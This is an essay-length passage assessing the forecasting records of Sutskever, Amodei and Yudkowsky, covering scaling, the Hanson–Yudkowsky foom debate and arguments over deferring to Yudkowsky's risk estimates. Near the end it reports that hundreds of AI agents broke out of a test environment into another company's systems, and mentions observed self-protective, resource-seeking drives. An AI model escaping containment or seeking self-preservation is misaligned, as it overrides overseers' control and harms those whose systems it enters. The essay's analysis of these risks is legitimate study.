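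Their success also changed what other people tried. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment, whereas research may produce nothing. He thinks scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until every company was doing the same thing. Language models have clearly beaten their rivals, but no rival has been tried with anything like the same budget, so we know less about the alternatives than the result suggests.

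People also tend to forget a successful builder's failed bets. In 2011 Sutskever and colleagues promoted a training algorithm called Hessian-free optimisation and reported that a standard recurrent network trained with it outperformed LSTMs. Three years later Sutskever was using LSTMs and ordinary gradient descent. Universe and the robot hand didn't lead to general AI either. Such failures are normal in research and don't discredit him, but a fair record would include every method he backed, and histories of language models mostly mention the ones that survived.

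The habits of a good builder also conflict with those of a good forecaster. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the program may have a bug, and researchers often can't tell which from the data alone. Sutskever says he keeps going because of a "top-down belief", based on simplicity, beauty and how the brain works, that something like this has to work. A researcher with a 10% chance of a huge breakthrough may be right to persist like this, but a forecaster who ignored contrary results in the same way would soon be giving bad probabilities. Some stubborn researchers turned out to be right, while others were just as stubborn about ideas that failed.

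### Sutskever's forecast of 2025

By November 2025 Sutskever had made a new public prediction. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He thought current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that a system that could learn as well as a person, and so become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away.

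His main reason was that the models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss.

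Three months later Amodei gave Patel a different explanation. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could roughly continue the pattern. Amodei thought reinforcement learning was going through the same change, as developers moved from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He agreed that people learn from far less data, but guessed that this "probably doesn't matter". He said pretraining was still bringing gains, and that reinforcement learning results were also improving steadily with more training.

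Events since then have favoured Amodei. By the autumn of 2026 language models had solved famous problems in mathematics and were writing most of Anthropic's new code, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method is running out. Sutskever has some defences. He had said that the models would continue to improve, and soon after the interview he added on X that progress wouldn't stall but that "something important" would still be missing. He also doubts that the recent growth in reinforcement learning should count as scaling. His hundredfold test hasn't happened yet, and the earliest date he gave for human-like learning is 2030. But these defences make his prediction harder to test. If a model can do original mathematics and still lack the important thing, he needs to say what that model would be unable to do.

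His predictions about how people would react have been more accurate so far. In the same interview, he predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems started to feel powerful. Less than a year later, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, was calling for a pause in some research, and Legg was willing to consider slower releases.

Sutskever and Amodei were both right about scaling, and Amodei says he learned part of it from Sutskever, but they now disagree about whether scaling is enough. Their records on scaling therefore don't show which of them is the better forecaster. Each runs a company whose strategy depends on his answer. Sutskever's company has far less computing power than its largest rivals and needs new ideas to matter more than size, while Amodei's is spending heavily on the assumption that they don't.

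## Yudkowsky's record on the danger and on the technology

Sutskever and Amodei are known for making the technology work, while Eliezer Yudkowsky is known for arguing, years before most researchers took the idea seriously, that it could kill everyone. His admirers and critics often talk past each other because they are judging different claims. He said early and often that advanced AI would matter enormously and be dangerous by default, but his own writing suggests that he didn't expect it to arrive as a large trained network.

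### What he wrote about neural networks

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky made fun of the idea that AI researchers had to choose between logic and neural networks. He explained backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, clearly and rather admiringly. But he was tired of hearing people call networks revolutionary when they had gone thirty years without producing real AI, and he added in the comments, "I'm no fan of neurons." He also thought that hand-written logical systems, the traditional rival, would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

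Yudkowsky wanted AI that its builders understood. He praised a robot that had learned to run in about a minute using roughly twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation. A language model is close to the opposite, since it has billions of weights that nobody set by hand. He also wrote that an ordinary trained network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

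A reader in 2008 would have looked for the answer somewhere else after reading this, though none of it flatly predicts failure, and Yudkowsky himself said that thirty disappointing years didn't justify any particular conclusion.

The passage that has aged best comes from a book chapter on AI as a global risk, which Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He complained that neural networks are opaque and that their developers hadn't been thinking about safety. His "nightmare scenario" was a world full of mature, powerful AI techniques that could be combined into a dangerous AI but couldn't be used to build a safe one without redoing decades of work. Many safety researchers would describe the present similarly. However, he gave the scenario no probability, and he was equally worried about evolutionary programming, which generates programs by random variation and selection and has mattered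 much less than neural networks.

AlphaGo changed Yudkowsky's view of the timing more than his view of the method. In January 2016, after it beat the European Go champion 5–0, he wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that little time might remain, unlike Deep Blue and self-driving cars. The Hubski user user-inactivated copied the post at the time. Yudkowsky took the result to mean that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were touching its foundations, but not that deep learning in particular "is going to be the Game Over algorithm". He guessed that the next sign might be a sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs, which language models brought about within about five years.

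Two months later, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) drew the more general lesson that an AI is "either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you". He joked that machines and the best human Go players had been about equal for a week in late January. This lesson has been a poor guide to language models, which for years have been better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. After AlphaGo's strange loss in the fourth game, he added a note about systems that are "superhuman with bugs". He said that MIRI hadn't thought about such systems in much detail, partly because they would arise only if AI did little or no self-improvement. The note fairly describes the models that came next, but MIRI had mostly planned for a different kind of system.

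In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a commenter wrote at the time that "Eliezer was probably wrong to bet against" neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. There is weaker evidence for the harsher claim that Yudkowsky was still calling symbolic AI the more likely route in 2015 or 2016. A critic who had repeated that claim from memory reread the old Facebook exchanges in January 2026, found that the memory was wrong in important details, and told readers not to rely on it.

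Yudkowsky has been fairly open about what he missed. Arguing with Paul Christiano in 2021, he credited Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei with bold and correct predictions about AI. Hassabis had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could conquer Go. Amodei had predicted that "stacking more layers" would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 "instead of just asymptoting and petering out". Yudkowsky did not credit himself with predicting GPT-3. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hadn't expected more layers of transformers to lead all the way to AGI, and that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. In a TED talk that year, his "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer.

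Branwen came to believe in 2020 that text prediction could lead to general AI. Yudkowsky reached this view later than Branwen and much later than Amodei. He does claim some credit for predicting how AI would develop, but he bases this on an older argument with an economist.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and used to share a blog with Yudkowsky. They debated the future of AI there in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. MIRI published the posts and a transcript as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and make the economy grow very fast. They disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

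Yudkowsky thought that once an AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, each improved version could do the same, and within weeks or even hours a single system could be far more intelligent than anything else in the world. He called this process "foom". He thought perhaps ten deep insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human level. A small team might find them and build "a brain in a box in a basement".

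Hanson compared this to the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that all help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few great insights and a head start were enough, the team should have advanced far beyond everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

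Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team was a poor precedent for self-improving AI. The mouse made its inventors a little more productive but no smarter, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements. He thought the better precedent was the appearance of human brains, which let one species overtake all the others.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on much of what determines the size of a winner's lead. Hanson listed factors, and Yudkowsky accepted them and added more. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller when competitors can copy one another, use common standards or need inputs from one another. So far language models have been closer to the second case. Nearly all of them are transformers, and rival companies hire each other's researchers and adopt each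 other's methods. But winning once may still make it easier to win again, if the company with the best AI can use it to do research faster than anyone else.

### Scoring it point by point

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, is the most detailed attempt to judge the debate. 1a3orn searched about 700 pages for predictions that later events could test, then asked of each one which man's readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years.

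| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hand-built database Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
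| Are algorithms much more important than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Will simple designs handle many kinds of task? | Yes, he later said | No, according to Yudkowsky | Unclear what each predicted |

Hanson was most wrong about Cyc. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, thought that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people should first type in a huge number of facts in logical form. Hanson admired the project and expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned to use ordinary writing first. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture", a judgment that now looks badly mistaken.

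Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance of succeeding. He proposed replacing all its English words with random strings of letters and seeing what it could still do. He thought it would be left with a little simple mathematics, because the other words meant something only to the people reading them. He was right about Cyc, but his objection gave no reason to expect that a network could learn so much from text alone.

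Hanson's best predictions were about sharing between AI systems. Yudkowsky had looked at the designs presented at AGI conferences and found it hard to imagine any two of them exchanging knowledge. He thought that even two AIs with the same design might learn about apples separately and end up with thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many different styles and then settle on one. This happened, and an improvement to the transformer can now help with speech, images and text. As 1a3orn points out, developers can even merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. That is a little easier than the case Yudkowsky described, since the two versions began as the same trained network, but Hanson still seems to have been right in general.

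Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. He reasoned partly from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought algorithms accounted for most of the difference between the species. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". According to 1a3orn, the computing power used in machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times.

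Yudkowsky's defenders could point out that his estimate was about running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one, but his team in the basement would have had to do both. His own answer, after GPT-3, was that AI depends on huge computers because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of any basic fact about computer science. This may be true, but it is no longer a prediction that anyone can test by watching what researchers do.

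The basement scenario fits recent history badly. Christiano wrote in a 2022 comment that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than in 2008. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano thought that fewer than ten people had worked on GPT-2, but that it was nowhere near taking over the world. As models became more powerful, the projects behind them grew, and most of the differences between companies came from how much each was willing to spend. He thought the argument was now about whether a $10 trillion company could quickly become a $300 trillion one.

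This doesn't refute foom, because Yudkowsky expected the explosion to begin only when AI could do most of the work of improving itself. But he also thought a small group might reach that point before the rest of the world noticed, and that looks wrong. Several companies are near the front, and investors and governments are watching them closely.

### How AlphaGo and GPT-3 changed the score

People's verdicts on whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right have depended a good deal on when they gave them. In March 2016, an economist writing for Econlib (2016) judged that Hanson had won and found neither of Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible. He added that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, when his younger son would be old enough to drive. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers well before then. He also wished, reasonably, that Yudkowsky had given a probability and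 a time frame.

That same month Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as evidence for his side. He argued that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, without needing to buy parts from other makers of Go programs. Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software* that one innovation by a small team can sometimes greatly improve a single product, though most gains come in many small steps. General AI, he argued, would need to be competent across nearly the whole range of mental work in an economy. He compared this to the abilities of a nation, which improve much more steadily than products do. He said he would change his mind if someone collected data on many software projects and found a class of AI programs whose advances were unusually large and general.

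In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than its predecessors without studying human games. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky summed up his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result supported it. Players had spent centuries developing their knowledge of Go, and the program had surpassed it in three days. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, since his theory had always allowed narrow programs to do well without human knowledge.

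At that point someone could reasonably have put Yudkowsky ahead on whether AI needs human knowledge. But general AI came from models that absorb a large part of everything people have written. 1a3orn notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the design of the network. This supports Hanson's belief that accumulated human knowledge matters. But he was wrong about how machines would acquire it, because he expected people to type it in or trade it between systems.

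Yudkowsky also told Richard Ngo that GPT-3 favored his views over Hanson's. He said that Hanson hadn't thought anything like it should exist, and that it was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued, which put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the whole collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. The nearest match was a claim that an AI able to do a job like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, which predicts breadth but not a simple design.

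1a3orn may be too cautious in calling this point unclear, because Hanson stated his view elsewhere. In interview notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that the brain seems to contain many different modules, and that improving any one of them would do little for the whole. This was his main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would be enough for human-level AI. On that view, a single network that can translate, program and write poetry would be surprising. Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI engineering would be general or specialised, and that Hanson looked typical.

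### Better than Hanson, but compared with whom?

1a3orn concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, but would accept any verdict from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky says he did better. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky clearly won on how far AI would progress, and calls Hanson's forecasts of the timing "particularly crazy". Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level and whether progress was speeding up, and extrapolated from their answers that it would take centuries. But Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky had the upper hand in the debate as a whole, because the question of a small group taking over was so important to it.

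Counting the rows of the table would be misleading because they are not independent. Knowledge and improvements both became easier to share when the field settled on one kind of network, so Hanson gets two points for what is nearly one prediction. Yudkowsky's two clear points come from separate questions, but rejecting Cyc took little foresight, since it had few admirers even in 2008.

More importantly, beating Hanson is weak evidence of how Yudkowsky compares with other people. Suppose that in 2008 Hanson had given a 0.5% chance that large networks trained on text would lead to general AI, Yudkowsky had given it 2%, and somebody enthusiastic about neural networks had given it 8%. Yudkowsky would score 2 bits better than Hanson and 2 bits worse than the enthusiast. These numbers are invented, but there were such enthusiasts, including Shane Legg. Comparing only the two debaters also leaves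 out anything they both missed, and neither suggested training a network to predict text.

The comparison may be more useful for judging their methods. Hanson tried to use only ideas that had already made successful predictions, mostly from economics, because he worried that people can't distinguish a theory that explains the past from one they have fitted to it. Yudkowsky relied on his own account of how human intelligence evolved, which seemed to explain a great deal but had never been tested on anything new. In 1a3orn's view, Hanson's caution was justified, because the economic ideas correctly predicted convergence and sharing, while the evolutionary ones led to wrong predictions about computing power. Cyc is an awkward exception, because Hanson also had a theory about why it should work.

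### Did he doubt their power or their safety?

Branwen has given the best-known defence of Yudkowsky's early writing on neural networks. He says that Yudkowsky never denied they could work, and mainly objected that they were black boxes, which nobody could make safe enough to trust with great power. Branwen agrees that this objection still holds. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Branwen himself and almost everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had achieved little beyond winning contests in reading handwritten digits.

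The 2006 chapter and an October 2013 conversation, published by Open Philanthropy as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), both support this. In the conversation, Yudkowsky said he would be much more worried about the algorithms of the time if someone ran them on a moon-sized computer. Five years earlier, he had used a moon-sized computer to illustrate how hopeless logical AI was. So by 2013 he seems to have thought that machine learning could become dangerous with enough computing power, although he didn't expect anyone to have that much.

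However, the same conversation shows that his safety objection was narrower than Branwen suggests. Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a neural-network vision system into a safe AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the network only perceived things and didn't make decisions. He was much more nervous about any part that chose actions or changed the AI's own code.

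Another critic collected Yudkowsky's remarks from around 2008 and asked whether someone who expected the deep learning revolution could plausibly have written them. The voodoo doll remark is hard to explain as a point about safety. The safety defence also doesn't help much if neural networks were the only method that was ever going to work, because in that case MIRI spent years looking for safer designs that nobody could have built in time.

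One defender has suggested that even if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he might have kept quiet to avoid encouraging people to build them. This is plausible, since in his post on AlphaGo he declined to describe a more general algorithm for the same reason that he doesn't discuss his ideas for bioweapons. But as the critic replied, he could have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a short code that reveals nothing at the time but can later prove what the text said. No one has shown that he did. The defender wasn't claiming that Yudkowsky had secretly predicted the success of neural networks, and there is no good reason to credit Yudkowsky with doing so.

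### The danger

Yudkowsky's record is much better on whether AI would matter. In the same 2008 post on neural networks, he pointed out that getting from the perceptron to backpropagation took 17 years, though in hindsight the idea looks like an afternoon's work. He used this to attack the claim that nobody needed to think about safety yet because AI was 30 years away. If simple mathematics can take decades, he argued, researchers have to start on the theory of safe AI long before they need it. That argument holds up well, and it doesn't depend on which kind of AI arrives.

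Yudkowsky also says that he judged AI's importance better early on than others in effective altruism did. This seems right. One longtime LessWrong reader recalls that the usual alternative views were that AGI would never matter, or that it was 50 to 100 years away. Hanson also thought machine intelligence would transform the world, so he isn't a good comparison here.

The claim that AI is dangerous includes several separate claims, some better supported than others. AI has become powerful, and its developers have trouble controlling what it does. Whether it will lead to human extinction by default is still unknown. 1a3orn wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 99% and Hanson put it below 1%, though the two would probably disagree about which futures count as doom. Current evidence can't settle which estimate is right, and Yudkowsky's being right that AI would be hard to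 control doesn't justify a figure of 99%.

Some critics also doubt that his argument applies to deep learning. He developed it when he imagined AIs that people designed by hand, and a reviewer of his recent book complained that he hadn't explained why it still applied to deep learning. Language models have also turned out to be more like people than the AIs he described, and better at understanding what people mean. His supporters can answer that trained networks make the problem worse, because nobody can read a network's goals from its weights the way a programmer can read a goal written in code.

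In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky warned that a system could behave well in 10,000 simulated trials and then fail in the real world, because real conditions would differ from the simulated ones. He also doubted that testing could ever make anyone even 90% sure that a superintelligence was safe. These are now central worries about language models. But he was planning for an AI whose builders had worked on safety from the start, with mathematical proofs for its most important parts, and he spoke of other people's AGI projects as something for 30 years later. Amodei understood better what companies would build. He expected Google to produce a broad, statistical vision system within 10 or 20 years. He was sceptical that AI made from such parts would necessarily be dangerous, though he now runs a company that says it exists because such AI might be dangerous.

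Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time and took part in the conversation, returned to it in the summer of 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had just broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which reminded him of what the early safety community had predicted. He asked Anthropic's Claude to judge how prescient four pre-2015 documents had been and which of their claims were most clearly false, then had it check its findings for mistakes.

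According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter was mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. Claude reached the same verdict on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper argued that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Claude found that researchers had since observed some of these drives, in systems unlike the ones Omohundro expected. Claude's main conclusion about the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

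Muehlhauser said he hadn't vetted the results. They agree with what a reader can find in the transcript and the chapter, but they are weak as independent evidence. Claude's training data already included how things had turned out when it classified parts of each document as describing "the problem". Claude is also made by the company of Amodei, one of the people it was assessing. And Muehlhauser chose only documents by people who were worried about AI or were discussing MIRI's plans. Running Claude with the same instructions on documents by a few confident sceptics from the same years would make it easier to tell how unusual it was to get the problem right.

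## Whether Yudkowsky's record is a reason to defer to him less

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to fail at aligning AI, and that people should help it "die with dignity", by which he meant that they should keep improving the odds of survival, however poor. Over the next three months, critics asked whether his past predictions were a reason to believe this one.

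Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the fullest case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). To defer to someone is to move your own belief towards theirs because of who they are, which is often sensible for people who haven't time to study a subject. Garfinkel's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people, especially newcomers, defer to Yudkowsky about how likely AI is to kill everyone.
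2. His record of predictions about technology is mixed at best.
3. His mistakes show a tendency towards dramatic views held too confidently.
4. So people shouldn't give his risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel wasn't telling people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky himself warns against deferring too much. He also took the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent, which he called extremely high. Yudkowsky's estimate was much higher, at close to 100%.

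The argument is about confidence in a risk estimate and has little to do with language models. The main connection is that Yudkowsky had underrated computing power and data.

### The six examples

Garfinkel considers two of his examples fairly clear-cut. Yudkowsky guessed in an essay he last revised around 1999 that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his small team at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, would build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

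Three more examples concern questions that are still open. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was very confident that a small team with little computing power could set off a sudden takeoff. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, and he recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks those arguments had large gaps and depended heavily on the assumption of a sudden takeoff. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky also emphasised "coherence arguments", which use a theorem to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. According to the theorem, any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a utility function. Garfinkel thinks little about the behaviour of advanced AI follows from this.

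The last example is that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay. Garfinkel hadn't properly read some of the works he mentioned, and he saw about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He still thought a selective list was fair because Yudkowsky had very devoted admirers and often drew attention to his own successes.

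### Is there a forecasting record at all?

A month earlier, the LessWrong user Jotto999 had made a different complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Jotto999 thought Yudkowsky was treating AI much as a financial pundit treats the economy when he keeps warning of a recession, says that nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit every time the market falls. In Jotto999's view, to earn prestige as a forecaster, a person has to register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

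Yudkowsky had provoked this by mocking the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts. In April 2022, after their median date for a weak form of general AI moved about five years closer, he wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that you had taken six years earlier. He also wondered what the forecasters would predict if asked what their own forecast would be in three years. In May, when DeepMind announced Gato, the date jumped closer again, and he mocked them again. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no forecasts on the site to compare with theirs.

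Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his question about the next three years had implied another shift, and that one came within a month. He claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Another user answered that if nothing had happened, he could have said he was only asking a question. A third user said the site's median moves a lot, and gave an 80% chance that at some point in the next three years it would be at least five years earlier, and an 85% chance that it would be at least five years later. Both happened, as the median went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038. So even if Yudkowsky had been certain that the median would move earlier, he would have beaten that user's 80% by only $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about a third of a bit.

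Jotto999 also had to correct the post, having originally written that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't said so in any of the quoted remarks, and Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". The change was fair, and it shows that even a critic who insists on exact wording can easily read too much into a vague boast.

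His defenders had a better example in a remark from December 2021, when Yudkowsky conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI "well before 2050". The Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. But this is only one prediction, and "well before" could mean 2045 or 2030. It is also a prediction about AGI, so a change in other people's opinions doesn't settle it. One defender treated it as a small piece of evidence and argued that people learn mostly from how well an idea fits what they already know. If only registered predictions counted, he argued, a lifetime of experience would be useless. That is a good reason for Yudkowsky to trust his own judgement, but it doesn't help a stranger, who can't see how well his ideas fitted the facts before he learned those facts.

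A commenter who liked Jotto999's post still thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in the community have a significant forecasting record. The commenter is right, and the lack of a record makes it hard to use Jotto999's criticism together with Garfinkel's, because most of Garfinkel's examples also fail the four requirements. The nanotechnology prediction has a clear date but no probability, and Garfinkel chose his examples by hand. Anyone who doesn't count Yudkowsky's vague successes as a record shouldn't count most of these failures either.

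### Whether people were deferring

Garfinkel cited the reaction to the "dignity" essay as evidence that people deferred to Yudkowsky. The essay alarmed many readers although it contained no substantial new argument for its conclusion, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect under another author's name.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied under Garfinkel's post that Yudkowsky had spent the previous autumn publishing conversations about why alignment is hard, which ran to hundreds of thousands of words, and that readers might have found his reasons convincing. Someone else doubted that many readers had got through the conversations, because they were long and badly organised and had no summary. Another commenter had carefully read Yudkowsky's next essay, a list of reasons to expect disaster, but said they would probably have skipped it if a stranger had written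 it.

That last comment shows why deference is so hard to measure. People choose which arguments to read based on reputation, and someone who reads only one side's best arguments may end up agreeing without ever deciding to defer. It seems safe to accept that Yudkowsky's reputation influenced people, but nobody in the discussion could say how much.

### Whether the record is mixed

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the use of the nanotechnology essay to digging up somebody's old school essays. Habryka said that he himself had believed as a teenager that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. He added that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 prediction "only a guess" and had repeatedly disowned the views he held before 2002. Another commenter under Garfinkel's post answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel thought it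 very unusual for someone in his late teens and early twenties to conclude that a new technology would soon kill everyone and then devote his working life to the problem, and he found that belief strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present one. Bensinger took the opposite view, because he thought more of people who act on unusual beliefs than of people who hold them and do nothing.

Both early failures are real, but they are old, and people learn. They would count more against Yudkowsky if he had never examined what went wrong. His defenders cited his 20,000-word series of essays about his early mistakes. But Garfinkel had read the essays mainly as an account of why Yudkowsky took so long to see that a superintelligence might be dangerous, which is a different mistake from getting a date wrong.

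The same prediction can also count for or against him. In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level, and a critic listed this among his failures. A defender replied that it was one of his better predictions. The defender guessed that it implied about a 15% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2030, at a time when even sensible people would have said 1%. If AGI arrives in those years, a 15% forecast would score 3.9 bits better than a 1% forecast. But that score depends on the 15%, which the defender supplied 24 years later and Yudkowsky didn't give himself.

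The open questions are harder to use as evidence. Habryka still expected a sudden takeoff and thought the early arguments for AI risk were sound, so he saw these examples as showing that Yudkowsky was right. Bensinger complained that Garfinkel had gone straight from disputed claims to a verdict on Yudkowsky's record. This objection is strong because readers can count the early arguments as mistakes only if they already think those arguments were weak, and in that case they learn nothing new from the fact that Yudkowsky believed them.

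Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose criticism of coherence arguments Garfinkel had cited, also thought the example needed more care. He rejects the argument that an intelligent AI must look to us like a utility maximiser and must therefore seek power. He has more sympathy for using coherence arguments to claim that machines that achieve things will probably have separate beliefs and goals, because that is efficient, and that they will be dangerous if their goals are bad. Shah thought Yudkowsky might have meant this and compressed it too much in an introductory talk.

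### Whether he is overconfident

The charge that Yudkowsky is overconfident has much wider support. Ngo thought there was a good case for it, and so did a commenter who would have deferred to Yudkowsky over anyone else in the world from about 2004 to 2014. The commenter advised people to think "we're probably doomed" without adopting Yudkowsky's 99% estimate.

Garfinkel's list, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a careful thinker makes a badly overconfident prediction 5% of the time and a reckless one does so 20% of the time. If each has made 50 predictions, a critic looking for five bad ones will succeed with about 98% of reckless thinkers and only 10% of careful ones, so a list of five is good evidence. If each has made 200 predictions, the critic will nearly always succeed with both, so a list of five is almost no evidence. Yudkowsky has been publishing his opinions since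 the 1990s. Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

Garfinkel first planned to make the stronger claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. That would have been better evidence, because a person has only a few guiding beliefs and a critic can't select among them. But he realised he couldn't defend the claim, so he dropped it and called his examples cherry-picked. Habryka pointed out that the two clear failures both came from the very start of Yudkowsky's career.

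Someone else in the discussion brought up Yudkowsky's claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event really occurs, was obviously true. Christiano didn't think this belonged in a track record, because nothing had happened since to show who was right, and he broadly agreed with Yudkowsky about the physics. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to compare many-worlds with the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because we could be deeply mistaken about physics and still be sure of that. This example supports the charge of overconfidence better than those that depend on Yudkowsky being wrong, because Christiano shares most of his conclusion and still finds him too sure of it.

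Yudkowsky's apparent overconfidence may have an innocent explanation. People may state an "inside view", which is what their own model of the world implies, or an "all-things-considered" view, which also allows for other people's disagreement. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky may always give his inside view while other people usually give the more cautious kind. Comparing their numbers directly would then make Yudkowsky look worse calibrated than he is, though Ngo thought it hard to tell this apart from real overconfidence. It was also unclear what Yudkowsky's number was. Shah had heard 99.99% second-hand, but another participant guessed that the real figure was about 95%, because Yudkowsky quoted the higher one only for a world "without miracles". Yudkowsky could have specified which kind of view his number reflected, and someone who wants to defer to him needs to know that.

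### From a mixed record to ordinary weight

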